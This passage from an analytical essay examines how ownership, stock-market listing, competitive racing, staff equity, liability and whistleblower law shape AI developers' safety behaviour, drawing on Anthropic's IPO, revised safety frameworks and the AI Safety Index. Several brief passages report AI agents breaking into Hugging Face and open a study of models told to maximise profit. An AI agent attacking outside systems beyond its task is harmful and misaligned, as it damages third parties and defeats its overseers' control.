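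There is a fairly strong case that this structure insulates Anthropic from shareholder pressure. If an activist fund bought a large stake and campaigned for directors who promised faster releases and less spending on safety research, as it could at an ordinary company, the campaign would almost certainly fail. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

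However, this insulation protects the founders' judgment whether it is good or bad. Popular AI objects that the structure gives a small group great influence, possibly for years, over AI safety, who can access Claude and how it may be used. The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

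Investors don't seem to mind such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that American technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, because founders of very promising companies can demand them more easily. Share returns also don't measure harm to outsiders.

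The founders' votes protect the mission well from impatient investors, but not from the founders themselves. Only the trust can protect it from the founders, so it matters a great deal whether they can overrule the trust.

### What a share price changes

The offering price of $83 a share was above the $70 to $78 Anthropic first suggested. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the offering at $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale. Existing holders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares in the public offering, so they received roughly $2 billion.

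According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), the banks could also buy up to 147 million more shares from Anthropic. If they bought all of them, Anthropic would keep about $117 billion after fees, which matches the estimate in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading.

None of these buyers can tell Anthropic what to do, but the share price they set can still influence it, most directly when it needs more capital. A company that sells new shares at a low price has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the $131 billion it already had plus the proceeds of the listing would cover less than a third of that. Revenue will have to pay for most of the rest, and if it falls short, Anthropic may need investors again.

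That need isn't urgent. Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, although the Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. With the cash Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model by a few months without asking anyone for help.

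The founders also have a personal interest in the share price, since a fall of $10 a share would cost each of them about $2.4 billion on paper. Their pledges to charity don't remove this interest, because a founder may want a higher price so that the donations can help more people. Employees who own shares have a similar interest, and they may hold votes that could decide the trust's future.

Like Amazon and Google, Broadcom is a shareholder that also has leverage over Anthropic as a supplier. It bought about $1 billion of shares, and it supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance part of the cost. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the additional financing Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. A supplier unhappy with a delay could put pressure on Anthropic without a vote by being less generous with chips or credit.

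A listing also makes disappointing results very visible. Mowshowitz reports that when Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter, prediction markets' estimate of its value fell by about 4%. That was before the listing, and he thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known about the bad quarter. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's structure gives its managers the right to pause, but they would have to do it while the share price was falling and staff and suppliers were watching.

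The same pressure can sometimes favour caution, because the share price would fall at once if a serious accident drove customers away.

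## Competition between developers and their safety records

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust both supervise companies that have to keep up with rivals. If competitive pressure is strong enough, developers should behave similarly regardless of who owns them. Economic models of technology races explain when this should happen, and developers' changes to their own safety rules since 2025 provide a test.

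### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When µ is large, capability decides the race, and teams gain little by taking fewer precautions.

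A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the amount of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

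s = µ / (e × n),

or complete safety if the result is 1 or more.

If two teams have µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and a starting safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so both teams cut. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With an enmity of 0.75, they stop at 0.67 and the chance of disaster is 33%. With an enmity of 0.5, they don't cut safety at all.

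Armstrong and colleagues also solved their model of the race for teams that know more, and found that the extra knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams with µ = 1.

| Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
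| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The last column is probably closest to AI today, because developers can compare released models on public tests but can't see each other's unreleased ones. In this case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A team that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of 0.3 if the enmity is 1, and 0.6 if the enmity is 0.5. If the leader were any more careful, the second-place team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

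More competitors also make this race more dangerous. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 67% risk, the same as two teams that hate to lose.

### Owners who could accept losing

An owner who wants only profit gains nothing from a rival's safe success, so its enmity is close to 1. A nonprofit whose mission is to benefit humanity should have a much lower enmity, because a rival's AI can also benefit humanity. If OpenAI kept its charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was ahead of it and help that project instead, it would act with no enmity. But the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to want rivals to lose, because the stake would probably fall in value if a rival won.

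One owner with low enmity can't make the whole race safe. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but when all teams know each other's capabilities, only the second-place team's enmity affects the result. A developer with a public-spirited owner therefore makes the race safer when it is behind, because the leader has less reason to fear that it will skimp on safety to catch up. When it is ahead of a hostile rival, it has to skimp on safety itself or risk losing. OpenAI's promise applies when another developer is ahead, which is when it would help.

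Distrust can have the same effect as enmity. Suppose a team values a safe AI equally whoever builds it, and believes it would build one with probability 0.8 but its rival with probability only 0.4. The team gains 0.4 by winning. It would gain the same amount if it thought the rival just as careful but valued the rival's safe AI half as much as its own, which is an enmity of 0.5. This may be why developers with public-spirited missions still race, since people who found a company to make AI safe usually doubt that others will.

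### Investors with stakes in several developers

Someone who owns shares in two rivals loses less when one of them beats the other. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind and 13.4% of Anthropic. If a safe success were worth the same at either company, Alphabet would gain 13.4% as much from Anthropic's success as from Google DeepMind's. Its financial enmity towards Anthropic would then be about 0.87, only slightly below the value of 1 it would have with no stake. Even if Anthropic held an equal stake in Google DeepMind, the risk in the last column of the table would fall only from 67% to 62%. Microsoft, which has its own AI models and owns about 27% of OpenAI, has somewhat more reason to accept OpenAI's success than Alphabet has to accept Anthropic's.

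An index fund that holds the same fraction of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft has no financial stake in which of them wins. It also owns shares in hundreds of other companies that an AI disaster could damage, so it has more reason than most owners to favour a slower and safer race. But investors with stakes in several developers mostly lack control. Alphabet's and Meta's founders outvote index funds, and Anthropic gives its investors Google and Amazon no votes. The founders who have control, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, have most of their wealth in one company.

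Such stakes can also hurt customers, because an investor who owns part of two rivals may want them to compete less on price and quality.

### Why competition can also improve safety

Competition seems to protect better against harm that customers notice. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

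The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting data for safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. The firms decide how much safety training to add themselves, and finally they compete for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less. The provider's data helps every firm, but it suits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own data does.

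In this model the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its competitors. The firm gains from this, but the industry as a whole gains less, because those customers are mostly moving from one firm to another. For example, if five firms sell moderately similar products and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that the firms aim for about 53% more safety data than would maximise their joint profits.

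More competitors don't always bring more safety. As the number of firms grows, each one sells less and has less to gain from avoiding accidents, so it sets a lower target for safety data.

The provider may invest too little in safety because it pays the whole cost of the work but shares the benefit with its customers. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and needs four times as much safety data to double the benefit to its customers. As long as the customers also invest, the provider then collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profits. The customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. The provider invests even less if it charges by the amount of text processed, as developers often do, than if it charges a flat subscription.

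Every company in Tsoy's model seeks only profit, so the model can't be used to measure how much ownership matters. But an owner of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic who cared about customers for their own sake could spend more on safety than the fees justify. Regulation could also help. In the model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces total investment in safety, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

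Tsoy's analysis explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and differs from the race model largely in who gets hurt. The same developer could face equally strong competitive pressure to stop its chatbot from insulting customers and to rush its tests of whether the chatbot would help with biological weapons.

### Safety frameworks since 2025

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further, uses it or releases it. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, so they are a good place to look for the effects of competition.

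Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced a new version without this promise (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant update so far.

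Anthropic's reasoning closely matches the race model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow those recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

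The argument's weak point is its assumption that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all wait for the others to pause first, none of them will.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. The main comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

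| Developer | Who controls it | Change to its pledge to pause | Remaining weakness, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | It can adjust its requirements in response to rivals | Its leadership can overrule its safety advisers |
| Anthropic | A trust and the founders | It no longer promises to pause alone | It has few numerical thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders | It has in effect dropped its earlier pledges | It is unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes |
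| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | It has weakened its pledge | The board has no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Elon Musk | The reviewers report no change | No procedure links a breached threshold to a decision about release |

Within about two years, a company controlled by a nonprofit, one controlled by a trust and two controlled by their founders all loosened the same kind of safety promise. This is fairly strong evidence that competition affects developers under every form of control. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have put anything durable in its place.

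Competition may not be the only reason Anthropic revised its policy. Rigid rules can be hard to apply, and two weeks before the revision Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. That could mean that the old rules were too vague to work, or that they were about to become burdensome. The original pledge was also weaker than many people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change points out that the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding itself.

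Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

Developers' safety frameworks still differ a lot. Anthropic's was the most detailed of those the reviewers compared, and includes outside reviews of its risk reports. Meta's and xAI's specify much less about who makes decisions. Mistral and DeepSeek have published no framework. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. That change depends on Anthropic's unusual structure, since few companies have a comparable body.

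### Pausing alone or together

In August 2026 OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its training, which competition is supposed to discourage. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a training method that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller-scale training, other research and its products continued.

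Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development over safety. It reports that the company had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. So at least one demanding rule survived OpenAI's revisions and apparently affected what the company did. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on complying with new laws, it also kept the framework as its foundation.

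OpenAI's pause is evidence against the claim that competition decides everything. It is weaker evidence that nonprofit control affects safety decisions. OpenAI's newsletter about the pause doesn't mention the foundation or its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases. The company also had commercial and legal reasons to stop, so a profit-seeking owner might have paused too. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The company told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to that attack, but another one could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits.

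The pause also lasted only two weeks. In the race model, the larger a developer's lead, the more precautions it can take without falling behind, and a company that expects to stay ahead or catch up quickly can accept a two-week delay. A six-month pause while rivals released better models would be a much harder test of any owner's commitment to safety.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it, but it won't promise in advance to do so alone. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of these calls depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms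 everyone can verify. None of the calls defines what would start or end a pause.

Developers could avoid the race problem by pausing together, if they could check on one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements for the most dangerous situations. Antitrust law may discourage these agreements, because companies that agree to delay their products are restricting output, and competition authorities normally treat that with suspicion. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even the possibility of an investigation may deter developers from cooperating, and proposes legal protection for joint safety work. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of cooperation the law allows. Changing ownership wouldn't solve this problem, since two nonprofits that agreed to hold back products could face similar questions.

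### Safety grades by form of ownership

The AI Safety Index also assesses developers' conduct more broadly. Its summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

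The table also includes the institute's count of the research on extreme risks that each company published from 2023 to May 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese developers.

| Developer | Form of ownership | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C | 2.28 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a founder-controlled company | C | 2.01 | 40 |
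| Meta | Founder-controlled company | D+ | 1.32 | 9 |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | D− | 0.88 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit company | D− | 0.87 | 4 |
| xAI | Part of a founder-controlled company | F | 0.65 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Founder-controlled company | F | 0.47 | 0 |
| Mistral | Private company | F | 0.33 | 0 |

The two companies with special structures ranked first and second and were the only ones that had published a whistleblower policy. Their scores average 2.47, against 1.11 for the four founder-controlled companies. But the gap between those averages is smaller than the range among the founder-controlled companies, which runs from 0.47 at DeepSeek to 2.01 at Google DeepMind.

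The comparison is also partly circular, because company structure is one of the institute's 37 indicators. Leaving out governance and converting the letter grades in the other five areas to numbers gives roughly 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. Anthropic keeps its lead, but the gap between nonprofit-controlled OpenAI and founder-controlled Google DeepMind nearly disappears. Google DeepMind has also published more safety papers than OpenAI, though these counts don't adjust for company size or the quality of the work.

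None of the nine companies had run controlled trials to measure how much its current flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. Each company got its worst grade, or close to it, on plans for controlling much more capable AI, and none got better than a D+ there.

The grades have other limits. The institute can't verify what companies report, so a developer that publishes a lot may score better than an equally careful one that doesn't. Reviewers were free to decide how much each indicator counted within an area. The evidence also predates both the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's pause, which could raise or lower OpenAI's grade.

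### What companies choose to study

Universities also study AI safety, so research offers another way to compare profit-seeking organisations with others. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, all nonprofit or public. The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025. With help from an AI model, the researchers classified 1,178 papers as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

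Strauss and colleagues' main finding is that companies increasingly concentrate on aligning and testing models before release and neglect what happens once people use them. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or copyright. The researchers think commercial incentives help to explain this, since a company has little reason to publicise evidence that its product does harm.

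The universities' figure was only 6%, however, so a lack of profit motive doesn't seem to be enough to fill the gap. Part of the reason may be that companies can see how millions of people use their models, while university researchers mostly can't. Researchers who want to study harmful conversations may therefore lack the data.

The companies didn't neglect safety research as a whole. It made up 15% to 18% of their papers on generative AI and 12% or 13% of the universities', depending on whether the published totals include the safety papers. The critics' account fits ethics and bias better, because by the end of the period only university researchers were addressing them. The study counts published work, so it misses any research that companies keep to themselves.

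### Why nine companies can't isolate the effect of ownership

If the nine companies in the index were ranked at random, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places one time in 36. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for their grades, but other differences between the companies could explain them.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company around safety, so their beliefs could explain both its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its test results. Alphabet is decades old and has large legal and security departments, while Musk founded xAI in 2023. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions about safety than the users of Meta's social networks do. The Chinese developers work under laws that partly replace voluntary frameworks. The three companies with the best grades also make some of the most capable models, so they have more dangers to test for and more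 money to spend on testing. With only nine companies that differ in at least these ways, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of ownership from the effects of the other differences.

Comparing each company with itself over time removes some of these differences. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, grades changed even though control of the companies did not. Meta rose from D to D+ under Zuckerberg, and the reviewers noticed a change of attitude after it reshuffled its managers. xAI fell from D to F under Musk. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, although both editions came out after its conversion in October 2025. The summer edition added indicators on major incidents and military use, so some of the grade changes may reflect the new indicators.

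## Pay, shares and liability as incentives

Some developers' safety grades have changed while control of the company stayed the same. One possible reason is that people inside a company respond to what they personally stand to gain or lose. Boards, courts and legislators can change those incentives without changing the owner.

### Staff shares

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, which usually vest over several years, meaning that the employee comes to own them in instalments. Someone who resigns over a safety dispute gives up any shares that haven't vested.

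When Anthropic listed, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is about $44 million each on average, or about $17 million if the total includes the seven founders' shares. If delaying a release cut the share price by 1%, the average employee would lose at least $170,000 on paper. A loss of that size could affect how staff argue about whether a model is ready, even if nobody pressures them.

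*Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) says most holders must keep the rest for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to 365. Both periods could end sooner after certain quarterly results. These rules stop a rush to sell, but they also give staff a reason to want good news just before a known date. A model released in time for that date could raise the price they get, even if problems with it appear later.

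Once employees have sold enough shares to be financially secure, they can object or resign with little financial risk. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, asks whether many will leave. If the most cautious people left first, the company could become less careful.

There is little direct evidence that shares affect safety decisions. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 while a share sale was pending, but they had other motives too. A study of other industries, *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017), found that research spending grew more slowly when more of a chief executive's equity was about to vest. Safety testing, like research, costs money now and brings any benefit later.

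### Shares as a way to keep people quiet

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose equity that had already vested if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from saying that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

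After the report, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company promised not to and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, so nobody knows how many it silenced.

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company throughout this period but didn't prevent the agreements. Publicity led OpenAI to drop them within days, with no change of owner.

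A private company can reward silence in subtler ways, such as by choosing who may take part in a share sale. Former employees may have no other way to sell their shares. A stock market listing removes most of this power, because shareholders can sell to anyone once the initial restrictions end.

### Pledges to charity

Employees who pledge shares to charity still have an interest in the share price, and Anthropic's donation programme for staff could strengthen it. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part, and that the company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer employees pledge.

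Suppose a long-serving employee has 1,000 shares and pledges 500. Charities will get those 500 and another 1,500 from Anthropic. If the price rises by $10, the employee gains $5,000 and the charities gain $20,000. Without the pledge, the employee would have gained $10,000 and the charities nothing. An employee who values the charities' gains as much as their own has two and a half times as much reason to want a higher price after making the pledge.

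Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also gains from growth, since the board may give it another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by a set amount.

People who care about good causes may also care about AI accidents, so the programme won't necessarily make them reckless. But an unselfish reason to favour growth may be harder to notice and resist than a selfish one.

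The founders' pledges are a weaker commitment because they aren't legally binding. Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees' money may also take years to reach anyone, because many of them use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no minimum annual payout.

### Paying executives for safety

A board can also reward executives directly for safety. Among the big AI developers, Microsoft comes closest to doing this, although its bonus rule covers cybersecurity and not the behaviour of AI models. Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems in 2023, and a government review criticised the company's security culture the following year. Microsoft then made security count for a third of the individual-performance part of its senior executives' annual bonuses.

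Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and received about $5 million instead of more than $10 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares. A pay condition that affects only the bonus can't outweigh rewards that depend on the share price.

No leading developer is known to publish a term that ties executives' pay to the safety of its AI. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) mentions no such condition in Dario and Daniela Amodei's pay. Each has a salary of $1.4 million. In 2026 each also received stock options and about 2.9 million shares worth about $244 million at the offering price. The shares vest over several years if the two stay at the company.

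Musk's two awards from SpaceX both depend on the company's market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Boards can therefore attach unusual conditions to very large awards. A safety condition would be harder to judge than the Mars one, but a board could, for example, cancel part of an award if outside reviewers found that the company had skipped a required test.

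Other companies' experience with bonuses for social and environmental goals is discouraging. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that about half of the large American companies in the S&P 100 index used them. Most of these companies rewarded a few narrow results for some of the people they affect, which could draw attention away from everything else. In almost all cases, outsiders couldn't tell whether the goals gave executives a real incentive or were just an easy way to pay them more.

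Both problems would probably be worse in AI. For example, a bonus for having few reported incidents would discourage executives from looking for them.

Deferred pay addresses the problem that a dangerous decision may look successful for years. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses. European Union rules require banks to defer at least 40% of these bonuses for at least four years, and to be able to cancel or reclaim them after misconduct or serious losses.

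*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) shows why regulators worried. The top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion, before both investment banks collapsed. They lost a great deal on the shares they kept, but they had already profited from earlier years.

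Deferring a bonus discourages risk-taking only if the executive's expected loss is large compared with the gain from taking the risk. Suppose an executive is promised a deferred bonus of $10 million for releasing a model on time, and skipping a test adds a 5% chance of a serious accident within four years. If the company would cancel the whole bonus after an accident, skipping the test costs the executive $500,000 on average. An executive whose shares would gain several million dollars from an on-time release would still have a financial incentive to skip it.

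*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models rules that require banks to defer managers' pay. It finds that moderate deferral can make managers more careful, but very strict deferral makes them less careful. Managers value money less if they have to wait for it, so a bank forced to defer pay for a long time may give them weaker incentives overall.

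### Harm larger than the company

Liability can make even a selfish owner careful, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a probability *p* of an accident that does harm *H*. The precaution is worth taking if

C < pH.

A company with assets *A* can lose no more than *A*, so if *H* is larger, a company that thinks only of money takes the precaution only if

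C < pA.

For example, a developer worth $1.5 trillion might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs other people $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would gain from spending $5 billion to prevent it. But the company's expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so it saves money by doing nothing. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the expected loss would fall to $750 million. A start-up worth $2 billion would have an expected loss of at most $2 million, although its model could do just as much damage.

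A developer cannot pay more in damages than it has, which weakens its incentive to prevent harms that would cost more than that. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it affects both nonprofits and profit-seeking companies. Limited liability has the same effect on shareholders, who can lose only what they paid for their shares. Liability therefore deters ordinary harms well, such as a chatbot's bad financial advice, but deters the largest disasters poorly.

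Compulsory insurance could help, because even a small developer would have to pay premiums to cover harm far beyond its own assets. Insurers would gain from checking the developer's precautions, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does through inspections. But they would cover losses only up to a limit, and they would have few past accidents to help them estimate the risk. A developer would also have a reason to hide bad test results from its insurer.

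The insurance available so far is small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for AI-related risks, less than a thousandth of the company's value.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts may soon have to decide how responsible a developer is for its agents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, which he calls "entirely foreseeable". He accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety.

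Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger so many people that they are a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants the court to make the company change these practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and asks for civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

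The demand that the company give up profits could matter most. Damages depend on the harm that victims can prove, and the Hugging Face attack may have caused little harm that a court can measure in money. An order to give up profits removes the gain from unsafe practices even if, by luck, nobody was hurt. But it is hard to work out which profits came from which unsafe practice.

OpenAI answers that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. If only one developer has to pay for a problem they all share, its rivals gain an advantage, although they may also take more care to avoid liability themselves. The court hasn't ruled on the allegations.

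The case also bears on whether ownership matters. Bonta has special powers over OpenAI because a charity controls it, but he could bring the reported claims against any company. If he wins, developers with ordinary shareholders will have as much reason to worry as OpenAI.

Florida's attorney general had already sued both OpenAI and Altman personally over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Personal liability puts pressure on the person who makes the decisions, while shareholders bear most of a corporate fine. But companies often insure their executives against such claims or agree to pay them, which weakens that pressure.

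### Protection for whistleblowers

Courts and regulators can punish only what they know about, and employees are often the first to notice a problem. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives some protection to employees who report one. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that few companies reach.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids these developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Covered employees are those who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

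Other employees are protected if they report a breach of the law. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who sees such a company ignore its framework can report a breach of state law. These developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates and the board gets quarterly ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

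According to the same analysis, it is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee, and contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The California Assembly records that amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty for breaking its safety rules from $10 million to $1 million. A company could exploit both gaps by giving sensitive work to contractors and defining its safety staff narrowly.

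Fines for retaliation are even smaller, at most $10,000 for each violation. Anthropic earned about that much revenue every ten seconds in the first half of 2026. Private lawsuits are a stronger deterrent, because an employee can claim damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway.

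Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law's protections are too weak as written, but that the state could make them work by interpreting them generously. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the state does so, because covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. The law protects reports to officials and colleagues but not to journalists, so it would have only partly addressed OpenAI's old exit agreements.

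A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees and stop developers from using contracts to make people waive its protections. It doesn't appear to have become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

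### Language models told to maximise profit

Companies increasingly use AI models to review documents and decide what to show managers. A model owns no shares and faces no legal liability, but its instructions can still influence what it reports. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this with eight models, each from a different developer.

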